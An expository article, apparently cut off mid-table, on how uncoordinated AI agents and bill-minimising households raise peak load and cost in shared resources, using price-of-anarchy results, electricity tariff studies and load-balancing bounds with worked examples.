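# How much uncoordinated AI agents would raise peak load on a shared compute cluster: the price of anarchy in selfish scheduling

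## What is compared: selfish and coordinated schedules on a shared cluster

In selfish scheduling, many users share the same machines and each user decides alone when, or on which machine, to run work. Several users may pick the same hour, making the machines busier in that hour than they need to be. Game theorists use the term "price of anarchy" for the ratio between the outcome that self-interested users reach and the one that a planner in charge of every job could have arranged. Researchers first applied it to traffic on computer networks and later to households that choose when to charge a car or run a heater. AI agents raise the same problem on computing clusters. An agent here is a program that decides by itself when or where to run jobs for its user, though in the theory it is any player who has that choice.

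### Jobs that can wait, and the busiest hour

A compute cluster is a group of servers under one operator. In clusters used for AI, most servers hold graphics processors (GPUs), and the number of GPUs hardly changes from hour to hour. *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (Zhou and Cavraro, 2026) therefore models each site with a fixed number of GPUs and requires everything that runs in a time step to fit within that number.

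Such a cluster mainly runs training and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters using large amounts of data, and a big run can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks. Inference uses a finished model to answer prompts. The cluster also runs jobs that take a few hours, such as testing a model or preparing data.

Scheduling depends most on whether a job can wait. A chatbot user expects an answer within seconds, while a nightly summary of a company's documents can run at any time before morning. *SageServe* (2025), a study of how a cloud provider serves language models, similarly distinguishes interactive requests from batch requests with deadlines hours away. In Zhou and Cavraro's simulation, the short jobs are due 6, 12 or 24 hours after they arrive. Base load is demand that nobody can move to another slot, such as interactive traffic. In the *SageServe* data, interactive traffic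 rises and falls with the day, leaving quiet hours for jobs that can wait.

The peak matters because an operator who promises to serve every request promptly must own or rent enough GPUs for the busiest slot, and many of those GPUs stand idle the rest of the time. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, describe a platform on which each online service holds GPUs for its own peak, while batch work runs on a separate pool sized for its own peak. They replayed a week of traffic from 1,100 GPUs that served mostly little-used models and calculated that other work could have borrowed about 38% of the GPU time. That is an idealised upper limit for an unusually idle part of the fleet, but it gives a sense of how much capacity held for peaks can go unused. An operator who has fewer GPUs than the peak requires must let jobs queue or turn them away.

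### Equilibrium, optimum and the two ratios

A slot is a time period, or one server in a time period, that an agent can choose for running a job. Its load is the total work that agents place in it.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own. The equilibrium is pure if every agent makes a fixed choice and mixed if agents choose at random with certain probabilities. The coordinated optimum is the schedule that a planner who controlled every job would choose for a stated goal. With these two terms,

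price of anarchy = (cost at the worst Nash equilibrium) ÷ (cost at the coordinated optimum).

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the measure in *Worst-case Equilibria* (1999). They wanted to know how much performance the Internet loses because its users and service providers act without an authority that steers traffic towards a common good. They compared the optimum with the worst equilibrium, since nobody guides the players to a good one; earlier work had mostly used the best equilibrium. They first called the measure the "coordination ratio", but by the journal version (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) the name was "price of anarchy".

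The formula does not define "cost", and Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati, in *Coordination Mechanisms*, point out that the ratio is meaningless until a cost is chosen. Natural choices include the highest cost that any player bears and the average cost. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the expected load on the busiest link, which is a peak. Jacquot, Beaude and colleagues (2017), in *Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid*, used the sum of all households' electricity bills. Both results are called the "price of anarchy", but little can be inferred about one from the other.

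Peak load therefore needs its own measure, the peak ratio. This is the highest load in any slot under the agents' own choices, divided by the lowest peak load that any schedule could achieve. It applies whether or not the agents' choices form an equilibrium.

### Four agents and two slots

In a small example, four agents each have one job to place in one of two slots, and the cost of a slot is the square of its load. The sixteen possible assignments produce three splits of the jobs: 4–0, 3–1 and 2–2.

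| Split | Arrangements | Peak | Peak ratio | Total cost | Cost relative to optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 |
| 3–1 | 8 | 3 | 1.5 | 9 + 1 = 10 | 1.25 |
| 4–0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 + 0 = 16 | 2 |

A planner would choose 2–2 for either goal. If the agents end up at 3–1, the peak is 50% higher than optimal and the cost is 25% higher.

Whether the agents would stay at 3–1 depends on what each of them pays. Under hourly billing, each user pays a unit price in each slot that rises with the slot's total load. Here the unit price equals the load, so the payments in a slot add up to the load squared. At 3–1, each of the three agents sharing a slot pays 3. An agent that moves to the other slot would pay 2, so it has a reason to move. At 2–2, moving would raise an agent's payment from 2 to 3, so everyone stays. Under daily billing, each user pays a share of the whole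 day's cost in proportion to total use. Each agent here pays a quarter of the total, and the move from 3–1 to 2–2 cuts that payment from 2.5 to 2, so the conclusion is the same. At 4–0, an agent would save even more by moving.

So a 3–1 split is not an equilibrium. The only pure equilibria are the 2–2 splits, so the price of anarchy over pure equilibria is exactly 1 for both the cost and the peak. By this measure, selfish scheduling causes no loss, even though half of the possible arrangements are 3–1 splits.

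Mixed equilibria, in which agents choose at random, change the answer. In the simplest example from Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, two agents with one job each choose between two links by tossing a coin. Neither can do better by favouring one link, so this is an equilibrium. They collide half of the time, so the expected peak is 3/2, while a planner would get 1. If the four agents toss coins in the same way, they split 3–1 half of the time. Their expected peak is 2.75 and their expected cost is 10, so the price of anarchy is 1.375 for the peak and 1.25 for the cost. The equilibrium holds only before the coins land. After a 3–1 split, any of the three agents that landed together would want to move if it could see the result, but by then its job may already be running.

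### A small loss in cost can hide a large peak

The gap between 25% and 50% in the example grows as the number of slots rises. Suppose 2,400 jobs run at an even 100 per hour through a day, and 50 of them then shift into a single hour, drawn about equally from the other 23. The peak rises by 50%, but the total cost, still load squared, rises by only about 1.1%, because one overloaded hour adds little to a sum over 24. So even if a proof shows that selfish users come within a percent or two of the lowest total cost, the peak can still be far above the lowest achievable one.

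The same thing happens in an electricity model built for other purposes. In *A Critical Assessment of Cost-Based Nash Methods for Demand Scheduling*, Najy, Crandall and Zeineldin (2013) searched every outcome of a small game with six users and six time periods and found 50 equilibria. From the best equilibrium to the worst, total cost rises from 157.58 to 163.58 cents, a little under 4%, and the ratio of peak to average load rises from 1.11 to 1.38. Because total use is the same in both, the peak is about 24% higher in the worst.

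Even a planner can face a trade-off between cost and peak. Zhou and Cavraro compared several schedules for a simulated fleet of 210,000 GPUs using a year of Californian electricity prices. When every job ran on arrival at full power, the mean daily peak was 229 megawatts. An optimiser given a flat electricity price reduced it to 192. When the optimiser used the real prices and could also move work between sites, the energy bill fell further, but the peak rose to 216 because the schedule packed work into the cheap midday hours. Neither optimiser was set up to minimise the peak, and these are peaks in power, not in the number of jobs. Still, the cheapest schedule had a peak about 13% higher than the flat-price one, with nobody acting selfishly. The term "coordinated optimum" therefore means little unless its objective is specified.

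### Equilibrium play and what agents actually do

A bound on the price of anarchy applies only to equilibria. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou conceded that an equilibrium "is not trivial to reach without coordination". To reach one, agents must know roughly what the others will do, or be able to see the result and then move their jobs. Agents that all submit at once, based on an old status report, can do neither.

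In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine language-model agents one job each and one last chance to run it, on either a server with room for six jobs or a server with room for two. The agents could not see one another's choices. With four of the five models tested, all or nearly all valid requests went to the larger server, so six jobs finished where eight could have. When all nine agents chose the larger server, each had a two-in-three chance of success, but any one of them would have been certain to succeed by switching alone to the empty server. This outcome is therefore not an equilibrium, and theorems that bound the loss at equilibrium do not apply to it. The agents did not know that nine of them remained, but telling two of the models the number did not remove the crowding.

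Selfish choices do not always lead to an equilibrium, even without such a failure of information. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Multi-Stage Machine Scheduling Games*, study jobs that pass through several stages and always join the least loaded machine. With more than one stage, these selfish choices need not produce an equilibrium, and Chen and Huang suggest calling the loss the "price of greediness".

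A worst-case figure can also overstate the peak that users reach by adjusting their schedules in turn. Najy and colleagues simulated this process 100,000 times in their six-user game, starting from random schedules, and no run ended at the worst of the 50 equilibria.

### The question, and who is playing

The household results look encouraging. In simulations by Jacquot and colleagues, hourly billing kept total cost within 0.1% of the optimum. To judge whether AI agents on a shared cluster would do as well, we need to know whether the household theorems apply to computing. If they don't, we also need to know which of their assumptions about costs and prices fail, and how far the load would then rise above the lowest achievable peak.

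The answer may depend on who the agents work for. The case closest to the theory is a public service with unrelated customers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one platform that serves a coding assistant, a nightly batch of summaries and a company's document search. Every job the platform admits adds to the load that the others face. Many of the customers' programs are now agents in a narrower sense, which *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a loop that alternates between calling a language model and calling tools. One task can require hundreds of calls, and their delays add up.

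The players may also be teams in one firm or several agents on one account. They can still crowd each other out, even though they share an employer or a bill. *HiveMind* (2026), which presents a scheduler for agents that share one access key to a model service, describes how agents that retry failed requests independently can add load when the service is already refusing requests.

Copies of one model may make the same choices even though their interests conflict. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) argues that agents which choose randomly and independently overload a shared resource at a predictable rate, while agents which reason alike from the same history tend to move together. The second pattern is synchronised choice, in which many agents make the same choice at once because they share a model, an input or a signal. It produces the 4–0 split in the four-agent example.

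Some clusters leave agents much less to decide. On the platform that Shi and colleagues built, a central dispatcher makes every placement decision, and Christodoulou and colleagues remark that the game-theoretic issues disappear once a central authority can enforce the allocation. But such a dispatcher only places the work that reaches it. The agent, or its user, can still decide when to send a job, whether to pay for faster service, and whether to retry a refused job.

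## Household electricity games: how much bill-minimising users raise costs and peaks

Energy researchers have modelled household electricity use as a game since at least 2010. Software in each home schedules electricity use for the hours that lower the household's bill. In most versions, users end up close to the cheapest schedule, and the peak usually falls too. Most of the exceptions result from how the bill is designed.

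### The household's problem

Each household needs a fixed amount of movable energy per day, such as 10 kilowatt-hours for a car, and its software sets how much to draw each hour. The hourly amounts must add up to the daily need, and each must stay between a minimum and a maximum. The maximum is zero when the car is away. Everything else, such as lights and cooking, is base load.

The cost of supplying the households' total load in each hour is convex, meaning that each extra unit of load costs at least as much as the one before it. Each household's daily energy use is fixed, so the software can change only its timing. Engineers track the peak with the peak-to-average ratio. Because the average load stays the same, comparing these ratios amounts to comparing peaks.

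### Daily billing: every household wants what the planner wants

*Autonomous Demand Side Management Based on Game-Theoretic Energy Consumption Scheduling* (Mohsenian-Rad, Wong and colleagues, 2010) proposed the model that later papers treat as the starting point. It uses daily billing, and because each household's daily energy use is fixed, its share of the cost is fixed too. A household that uses 3% of the energy pays 3% of the cost, so it can lower its bill only by lowering the cost of the whole system.

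That alone does not prove that the households reach the best schedule, because they act one at a time, while a planner can move several of them together. But if the cost is convex and households can split their load finely, any joint change that lowers the total cost breaks down into one change per household, and at least one of those changes, if small enough, would lower the cost by itself. So if no household wants to change its schedule, no planner could lower the total cost either. Mohsenian-Rad and colleagues prove that the equilibrium exists, that it is unique when the cost is strictly convex, and that it minimises total cost, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1. They also prove that a household cannot gain by announcing a false schedule to the others.

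They tested the scheme in a simulation of ten households, each with 10 to 20 appliances that could move and 10 to 20 that could not. In the comparison case, every appliance started as soon as its owner allowed. The scheduling software lowered the peak-to-average ratio from 2.1 to 1.8 and the daily cost from $44.77 to $37.90, which are falls of 14% and 15%. (The 17% and 18% printed in the paper measure the gaps from the lower figures.)

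A further test on 50 random scenarios compared the equilibrium with the lowest peak any schedule could reach. The average peak-to-average ratio was 1.8325 at equilibrium and 1.8315 at the minimum, so the equilibrium peak was about 1.0005 times the minimum. Without scheduling software, the average ratio was 2.3439, so the peak was about 28% above the minimum.

The near-perfect figure is partly due to the set-up. About half of the load could not be moved, and demand was highest in the evening, so the fixed load probably limited how far the software could lower the peak. Even if all the load had been movable, the cheapest schedule would not have been flat. The simulated cost in each hour was a coefficient times the load squared, and the coefficient was 0.3 cents from 8 a.m. to midnight and 0.2 cents overnight. Total cost is lowest when each hour's load is inversely proportional to its coefficient,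 so each night hour would carry 1.5 times the load of a day hour. The peak would then be about 29% above that of a flat schedule, with the price of anarchy still exactly 1. When Mohsenian-Rad and colleagues made 90% of the load movable, the peak-to-average ratio fell to 1.35, still above the ratio of 1 that a flat schedule would have.

### Hourly billing: a small loss, if the forecast is right

Under daily billing, a household that draws all its power at 7 p.m. pays the same as one that draws the same amount at 3 a.m. Hourly billing fixes this by charging more for power used in busy hours.

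Jacquot and colleagues used data from 30 Texan homes to compare the fairness of the two bills. They compared each household's share of the total bill with the share of extra cost that it caused, and added up the differences. The sum was about 1% under hourly billing and 3.2% under daily billing.

Under the fairer bill, a household's own interest no longer perfectly matches the common interest. A household that moves one more unit of electricity into an hour raises the unit price for everyone using that hour, but it pays the increase only on its own consumption. Other households pay the rest, so it has too little reason to avoid raising the price.

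In *Analysis and Implementation of a Hourly Billing Mechanism for Demand Response Management*, Jacquot, Beaude and colleagues (2017) assume that the unit price in each hour is strictly increasing and convex in load, so each added unit of load raises the price by at least as much as the last. Prices may differ from hour to hour. Under these assumptions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, whatever limits the households place on their hours.

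The bounds on the loss require the narrower assumption that prices are affine, meaning that they have a fixed part plus a part proportional to load (*a* + *b* × load). An earlier result for congestion games shows that the price of anarchy with affine prices is at most 1.5. This guarantee is nearly useless because, in the Texan data, the charging times that car owners chose without any incentive cost only 19% more than the optimum. A scheme that ended up 50% above the optimum would be worse than no scheme.

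Jacquot and colleagues therefore derived a tighter bound, which holds when prices do not differ too much between hours. For each hour, take *a* ÷ (*b* × *M*), where *M* is the most movable load that the hour could hold. Let *r* be the smallest of these values and let *s* = 1 + *r*. Then

price of anarchy ≤ ½ × (1 + √(1 + 1/*s*²) + 1/(2*s*)).

With no fixed part in the price, *s* is 1 and the bound is about 1.457. The bound falls towards 1 as the fixed part grows. It averaged 1.271 over the simulated days, while the ratio in the simulation was only 1.017.

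The simulation covered 30 electric cars during January 2016. Its full results show that selfishness was the smaller of two problems:

| Schedule | System cost for the month | Above optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with perfect forecasts | $1,056.8 | – |
| Equilibrium with perfect forecasts | $1,075.2 | 1.7% |
| Equilibrium recomputed every hour | $1,131.1 | 7.0% |
| Equilibrium computed once, at noon | $1,231.6 | 16.5% |
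| No coordination | $1,257.2 | 19.0% |

The paper reports that uncoordinated costs are 16% higher, but 16% is the saving as a share of the uncoordinated cost. Prices here depend on base load, which the software has to predict. When the software planned once at noon and kept to that plan, forecast errors eliminated almost all of the benefit. Planning again every hour recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

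The 1.7% also looks large compared with the 0.1% that Jacquot and colleagues found in their comparison of daily and hourly bills for similar homes. The prices explain at least part of the difference, because the ratio gets closer to 1 as the fixed part of the unit price becomes more dominant. At average base load, the fixed part equals the effect of about 260 kilowatt-hours of movable load in the comparison study, but only about 50 in the later one.

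A price of anarchy near 1 is reassuring about the peak only if the cost function rises with congestion. Jacquot and colleagues point out that if prices did not depend on load, every household could pick the cheapest hours and the result would be optimal. That holds for the cost as defined, but all the households might pick the same hour, and the price of anarchy would still be 1 because the cost function has no penalty for crowding.

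### When users care which hour they get

In the models so far, households can rule out some hours entirely and choose among the rest only by the effect on their bill. *Demand Response in the Smart Grid* (Jacquot, Beaude and colleagues, 2017) gives each household a preferred schedule and a discomfort cost that grows with the squared distance from it. A weight *w* between 0 and 1 sets how much the household cares about comfort relative to its bill. The cost used to calculate the price of anarchy now includes discomfort.

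The ranking of the two bills reverses. In simulations with the Texan data, the price of anarchy under daily billing rose from 1 to a maximum of 1.122 at a weight of only 0.06, while under hourly billing it never exceeded 1.0015. Hourly billing also gave the lower system cost, excluding discomfort, at every weight above about 0.0003.

The reason is that daily billing spreads the extra cost over everybody's bill when one household insists on charging at 7 p.m. With 30 equal households, that household pays one thirtieth of the extra cost. Under hourly billing, it pays the evening price for all the power it draws then.

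For two slots, Jacquot and colleagues solve the game exactly, and their formulas give the peak as well as the cost. Suppose that the cost of each slot is its load squared, that there is no base load, and that all *N* equal users would prefer to put everything in the same slot. A flat schedule is possible, so the lowest achievable peak is half of the total load. The peak ratio is then

- 1 + *w* under daily billing;
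- 1 + 2*w* ÷ (1 + *w* + (1 − *w*)*N*) under hourly billing.

With 30 users and a weight of one half, the peak is 50% above a flat load under daily billing and about 6% above it under hourly billing. A planner who also counted discomfort would leave the peak about 3% above flat. Daily billing no longer gives a perfect result in this version of the game, which is probably the more relevant one for users of computing services because they usually care about delay.

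### What happens as the number of users grows

Under hourly billing, thousands of selfish users often do less damage than ten. In *Price of anarchy in electric vehicle charging control games*, Deori, Margellos and Prandini (2016) studied electric cars that pay a unit price proportional to the total load in each hour, including base load. They show that the equilibrium minimises the system's cost plus an extra term, the sum of each car's squared consumption with the hours weighted by price. If the fleet doubles, the extra term roughly doubles, while the system cost roughly quadruples, because twice as many cars pay a price that is twice as high. The extra term therefore matters less as the fleet grows, and the price of anarchy tends to 1. When the cars' energy needs lie between fixed limits, the excess cost shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of cars.

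Paccagnan, Parise and Lygeros (2018), in *On the Efficiency of Nash Equilibria in Aggregative Charging Games*, showed how far this result extends. If every hour has the same price function, and that function is a constant times a power of the load, the price of anarchy tends to 1 as the number of cars grows. For any other common price function that meets their technical conditions, they construct a sequence of ever larger games in which the price of anarchy does not tend to 1, although these games place unusual restrictions on when cars may charge.

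When the unit price is a power of the load, selfish users in a very large population produce the same schedule as a planner minimising total cost. Each user ignores its own effect on the price and moves load from expensive hours to cheaper ones until unit prices are equal in all the hours used. A planner would instead equalise marginal costs, where the marginal cost is the price of one more unit plus the extra amount everyone else pays because that unit raises the price. If the price is proportional to load, the marginal cost is twice the price in every hour. If the price is proportional to the load squared, it is three times the price. Because the ratio is the same in every hour, equalising prices also equalises marginal costs.

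When the price functions differ between hours, that proportion can fail. For affine prices, Paccagnan and colleagues show that the limit of the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, and they simulate a case that converges to about that figure. In the simulated case, each car needs 9 units of energy. The unit price is fixed at 0.15 in the nine hours up to 1 a.m., and is 0.15 times the average load per car in the nine hours after that. The later hours are cheaper until each carries one unit per car, which happens only when all the charging has moved there. Each car then pays 1.35. A planner would move only half of the charging into the later hours, at a cost of 1.0125 per car, so the ratio is 4/3.

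Selfish charging raises the peak more than it raises the cost. The selfish cars put one unit in each of nine hours and leave the other nine empty. Spreading the charging evenly over all 18 hours would need only half a unit per hour and would cost no more than the planner's schedule. The peak ratio is therefore 2, while the price of anarchy is 1.33.

### A two-slot example: the same users, two ways of charging them

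Time slots can have different price functions just because their base loads differ. Suppose there are two slots, with a base load of 20 in slot 1 and none in slot 2. Nine equal users have 80 units of movable load between them, and the system cost of a slot is its total load squared. The schedule with the lowest system cost has a total load of 50 in each slot.

In one version of hourly billing, the unit price equals the slot's total load, base load included. Let *x* and *y* be the movable loads in slots 1 and 2. A user who shifts a little load compares the price in each slot plus the effect on its own bill of pushing that price up, which is a ninth of the movable load there. At equilibrium

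20 + *x* + *x*/9 = *y* + *y*/9, with *x* + *y* = 80.

The solution is *x* = 31 and *y* = 49, so the slots carry 51 and 49. The peak is 2% higher than under a flat load, and the system cost is only 0.04% higher.

Now suppose that the base load has its own contract and the users pay only for the cost that they add to it. In slot 1 this is (20 + *x*)² − 20², or 40*x* + *x*², which makes the unit price 40 + *x*. In slot 2 the unit price is *y*. The same comparison gives

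40 + *x* + *x*/9 = *y* + *y*/9.

Now *x* = 22 and *y* = 58, so the slots carry 42 and 58. The users have shifted so much use away from the slot with base load that the other slot has become the peak, 16% above flat. The system cost is 5,128, about 2.6% higher than the 5,000 for a flat load.

Charging users for exactly the cost they add produces this perhaps surprising result because it sets the price at the average cost of the added load, while the planner cares about the cost of the last unit. The last unit costs 40 + 2*x* in slot 1 and 2*y* in slot 2, so the price is too low by *x* in slot 1 and by *y* in slot 2. Because *y* is larger than *x*, slot 2 looks cheaper relative to slot 1 than it is.

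The number of users pushes the two versions in opposite directions:

| Equal users | Price on total load: slot loads | Peak above flat | Price on added cost: slot loads | Peak above flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 / 45 | 10% | 50 / 50 | 0% |
| 9 | 51 / 49 | 2% | 42 / 58 | 16% |
| 99 | 50.1 / 49.9 | 0.2% | 40.2 / 59.8 | 19.6% |

A single user who pays for all the added cost behaves as a planner would, so costs exceed the planner's only when other users join. When the price depends on total load, this excess disappears as the number of users grows. The theorem of Deori and colleagues covers only this form of pricing.

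Both versions occur in the literature. Deori and colleagues put the price on total load, while Jacquot and colleagues charge the movable load for the increment it adds. The peaks simulated by Jacquot and colleagues may have been less than 16% too high. In their comparison of the two bills, car charging used only about a fifth of all energy, so there was much less movable load to raise the peak. They also describe the load under hourly billing as close to the optimal one, though less flat.

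### Charging for the peak itself

Some utilities use a coincident-peak charge, under which a customer pays a very high price for the electricity it used in the one hour when the whole system's load was highest. Texas applies the charge to the peak hour of each month from June to September. *Gaming on Coincident Peak Shaving* (Chen, Sethuraman and Xu, 2025) puts it at about $67 per kilowatt-hour in 2023 and cites an official estimate that it lowers demand at peak times by 3,500 megawatts, roughly 4% of that year's peak. This is some evidence from a real grid that large users respond to such a price. However, nobody knows which hour will count until it has passed, and users' own reactions can change which hour it is.

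Chen and colleagues model two customers and two periods. Each customer pays for the electricity it uses in whichever period turns out busier, and bears a discomfort cost that grows with the square of the load it moves to the other period. Chen and colleagues prove that the peak at equilibrium always equals the peak a planner would choose to minimise the customers' combined costs, but the combined cost at equilibrium can be higher than under the planner.

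In the paper's numerical example, the extra cost comes entirely from the discomfort of shifting use. Customer X uses 6 units in period 1 and 3 in period 2, and customer Y uses 3 and 10, so the totals are 9 and 13. The planner shifts 2 units out of period 2, two-thirds of a unit from X and one and a third from Y, and both periods end at 11. They also end at 11 at equilibrium, but Y moves 3.5 units out of period 2 while X moves 1.5 units into it, even though period 2 was already busier. Each customer levels its own use so that it pays the same whichever period becomes the peak. The peak charge is the same in both cases, but discomfort is about six times as large at equilibrium, which makes the total cost 12.5% higher.

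This reverses the usual pattern, in which costs rise a little and the peak rises a lot. An operator who cares only about capacity might be happy to accept it. But the proof assumes two periods and customers who know the others' total demand. Over a summer, many hours might become the peak, and a customer who guesses wrong may move load into the peak hour.

### Loads that come in blocks, and users who move at once

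The six-user game of Najy and colleagues has 50 equilibria, which seems to conflict with the uniqueness theorems. This is probably because the theorems assume a household can divide its load as finely as it likes, while users in a game small enough to search completely must choose from a finite list of schedules.

Even under daily billing, indivisible loads can leave users stuck with a schedule that none of them can improve alone. For example, five jobs of sizes 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 might share two identical slots, each with a cost equal to its load squared. The best split puts the two 3s in one slot and the three 2s in the other, for loads of 6 and 6 and a total cost of 72. If one slot instead holds 3, 2 and 2 and the other holds 3 and 2, the loads are 7 and 5 and the cost is 74. Moving a 2 out of the fuller slot just swaps the totals, and every other single move makes things worse. Only exchanging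 a 3 for a 2 would help, and that takes two users. This leaves the peak about 17% above the minimum and the cost less than 3% above.

This is a real limit on the household theorems, and later work on hourly billing, by Jacquot and colleagues among others, does not address it because it also assumes divisible loads. However, in simulations by Najy and colleagues, users who adjusted in turn never ended at the worst equilibrium. Also, when two slots are identical, their loads at equilibrium differ by no more than the smallest job in the fuller slot, so many small jobs come close to the divisible case. Ten thousand documents waiting for a summary can therefore be spread across time slots nearly as freely as the charging of a car battery. Bounds for indivisible jobs, such as a training run that needs all its GPUs at once, come from the theory of load balancing.

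The timing of users' moves can do more damage than block size. In the earlier example, nine users have 80 units of movable load. If they all start in slot 1, it carries 100 units and slot 2 is empty. Each user then moves to slot 2, which changes the loads to 20 and 80. Slot 1 now looks better, so they all move back. Under both daily and hourly billing, they go back and forth forever if they keep reacting at the same moment, but settle at the equilibrium if they take turns.

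The household schemes have rules to prevent this. Mohsenian-Rad and colleagues prove that their procedure converges if no two households update at the same time, and they suggest that the utility assign turns. In their simulation, ten households needed 22 updates. Jacquot and colleagues also saw simultaneous reactions prevent convergence, and they offer an alternative in which everyone adjusts at once but only by a small step. In both schemes the software exchanges and revises planned loads before anyone draws power, whereas agents that submit jobs as work arrives have no chance to revise their plans together first.

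### Fixed off-peak prices

Many households have a simpler contract, with one price for peak hours and a lower one for the rest. The utility sets both prices in advance and doesn't adjust them to load. Users have a reason to avoid the peak hours, but they can't tell from the price which of the cheaper hours are filling up. If enough of them shift into the same cheaper hours, they can create a rebound peak there.

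Jacquot and colleagues simulated this with their Texan homes. Electricity cost 2.84 times the off-peak price from 7 to 9 a.m. and from 5 to 9 p.m., so households moved their car charging to randomly chosen cheap hours whenever they could. Some of those hours became congested, and system cost came out about 13% above the optimum, compared with 19% when households had no incentive. The tariff therefore captured less than a third of the possible saving. Random choice is also a fairly favourable assumption, because owners who all set a timer for the start of the cheap period would probably crowd together more.

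Prices that change every hour may not prevent the problem if each household reacts to them separately. Mohsenian-Rad and colleagues warn of "load synchronization" under real-time pricing, in which much of the load moves from a typical peak hour to a typical off-peak one and the peak-to-average ratio barely improves.

In the two-slot example, if slot 1 has a fixed high price and slot 2 a fixed low one, all 80 units go to slot 2 and stay there because its price doesn't rise with load. If the users had started evenly spread, with slot loads of 60 and 40, the tariff would have raised the peak from 60 to 80. For the same nine users, the peak at equilibrium is 50 under daily billing, 51 when the price follows total load, and 58 when it follows only the added cost. In these models, selfish users often come close to flattening the load, and the peak rises mainly when the price ignores load or follows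 the wrong measure of it. The way AI services set prices therefore matters for their peaks.

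## Load-balancing and queueing games: bounds on the peak itself

The household theorems bound total cost, and a schedule with a low total cost can still have a high peak. Theorists who study load balancing usually define cost as the highest load on any machine, so their price of anarchy is the ratio of the peak at the worst equilibrium to the lowest achievable peak. They also assume that jobs are indivisible, whereas the household theorems apply to loads that users can split finely.

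### The load-balancing game

Each agent has one job of a given size and picks one of *m* slots for it. A slot's load is the total size of the jobs in it, and an agent's cost is the load of the slot it picked, including its own job. On a real server this happens if all the jobs run side by side and finish together, one of several rules that Caragiannis and Fanelli (2016), in *An almost ideal coordination mechanism for unrelated machine scheduling*, compare. (Some other rules lower the worst-case peak.)

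Hourly billing leads to the same game. If every slot has the same price function, an agent with a single indivisible job pays least in the slot with the lowest total load, including its own job. The results below therefore fill part of the gap left by the household theorems, at least when each agent has one job.

A pure equilibrium always exists. Suppose a job of size *w* leaves a slot with load *A* for one with load *B* because *B* + *w* is less than *A*. The sum of the squared loads then falls by 2*w*(*A* − *B* − *w*), which is positive. If agents move one at a time, and only when they gain, the sum falls with every move, so no assignment can recur. The number of assignments is finite, so the agents must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

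### Why the peak is less than twice the minimum

Let *L* be the load of the fullest slot at a pure equilibrium, and let *P* be the lowest peak that any schedule can achieve.

1. If the fullest slot holds only one job, no schedule has a lower peak, because every schedule must put that job somewhere. The ratio is then 1.
2. Otherwise the slot holds at least two jobs, so the smallest of them has a size *w* of at most *L*/2.
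3. That job cannot gain by moving. In another slot with load *ℓ* it would face *ℓ* + *w*, so *ℓ* + *w* ≥ *L*, and therefore *ℓ* ≥ *L* − *w* ≥ *L*/2. Every other slot is at least half as full as the fullest one.
4. The total load is therefore at least *L* + (*m* − 1)*L*/2, which equals (*m* + 1)*L*/2.
5. No schedule can have a peak below the average load per slot, so *P* ≥ (*m* + 1)*L*/(2*m*).
6. Dividing gives *L*/*P* ≤ 2*m*/(*m* + 1), which is the same as 2 − 2/(*m* + 1).

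Chen, Penna and Xu (2018), in *Selfish Jobs with Favorite Machines*, list this as the exact price of anarchy for *m* identical machines, so no tighter bound is possible. For two slots it is 4/3, and jobs of sizes 2, 2, 1 and 1 reach it. If both 2s are in one slot and both 1s in the other, the loads are 4 and 2. No job gains by moving, because a 2 would still face a load of 4 and a 1 would face 5. A planner would pair each 2 with a 1, for a peak of 3. The gap remains even without the tie. If the small jobs have size 1.01, a large job would face a higher load by moving, and the peak is still about 33% above the planner's.

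The same thing can happen over a day with 24 hourly slots. Suppose two jobs of size 24 share one hour, while 552 jobs of size 1 fill the other hours to a load of 24 each. Neither large job gains by moving, because the load in its new hour would also be 48. A planner could cut the peak from 48 to 25, a ratio of 1.92, even though the sum of the squared loads is less than 4% above its minimum.

Letting agents agree on joint moves does not improve the worst case on identical slots. According to Chen, Penna and Xu, the same bound holds for equilibria in which no group of agents can move together so that every member gains. In the small example, swapping a job of size 2 with a job of size 1 would lower the peak to 3, but the agent with the smaller job would refuse because it would end up in a slot with a load of 3 instead of 2.

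All of this trouble comes from large jobs. If every job has size 1, step 3 says that no slot's load is more than one below the fullest slot's. With *n* jobs the peak is then *n*/*m* rounded up, which no schedule can beat, so every pure equilibrium is optimal. For unequal jobs, the same step shows that the peak exceeds the average load by less than the size of the smallest job in the fullest slot. If no job is bigger than 1% of the average slot load, selfish agents end up within 1% of the lowest possible peak. (When agents choose at random, the worst case is worse, even on identical slots.)

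### Base load, and agents who choose only once

Real slots already carry base load, which breaks step 2 because the fullest slot may hold a single large job on top of work that nobody can move. A slightly weaker argument still works. If the fullest slot holds nothing movable, no schedule could lower the peak. If it holds a movable job, that job is no bigger than *P*, so every other slot has a load of at least *L* − *P*. Adding up the loads as before gives *L*/*P* ≤ 2 − 1/*m*.

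Two slots are enough to reach this bound too. Hour 1 has a base load of 1 and a job of size 2, and hour 2 has a job of size 1. The loads are 3 and 1, and the large job would still face a load of 3 if it moved. Swapping the two jobs would give loads of 2 and 2, so the ratio is 1.5.

Chen and Huang get the same figure of 2 − 1/*m* for agents who arrive one after another, join the least loaded machine and cannot move again. The figures match because a job that can't move is base load for everyone who comes later. They show that such agents produce the same schedule as list scheduling, a simple dispatching rule for which Ronald Graham proved the bound in the 1960s. With 24 slots and no base load, the worst case is 1.96 if agents choose once and 1.92 if they keep revising. Letting agents revise their choices therefore improves the worst case only slightly, provided that each agent sees the current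 loads when it chooses.

### Deadlines, unequal servers and jobs with several stages

The remaining assumption is that every job can use every slot equally well. The bounds get worse without it, in some cases much worse.

| Departure from identical slots | Worst-case ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs can use only some of the slots | grows like log *m* ÷ log log *m* | Chen, Penna and Xu |
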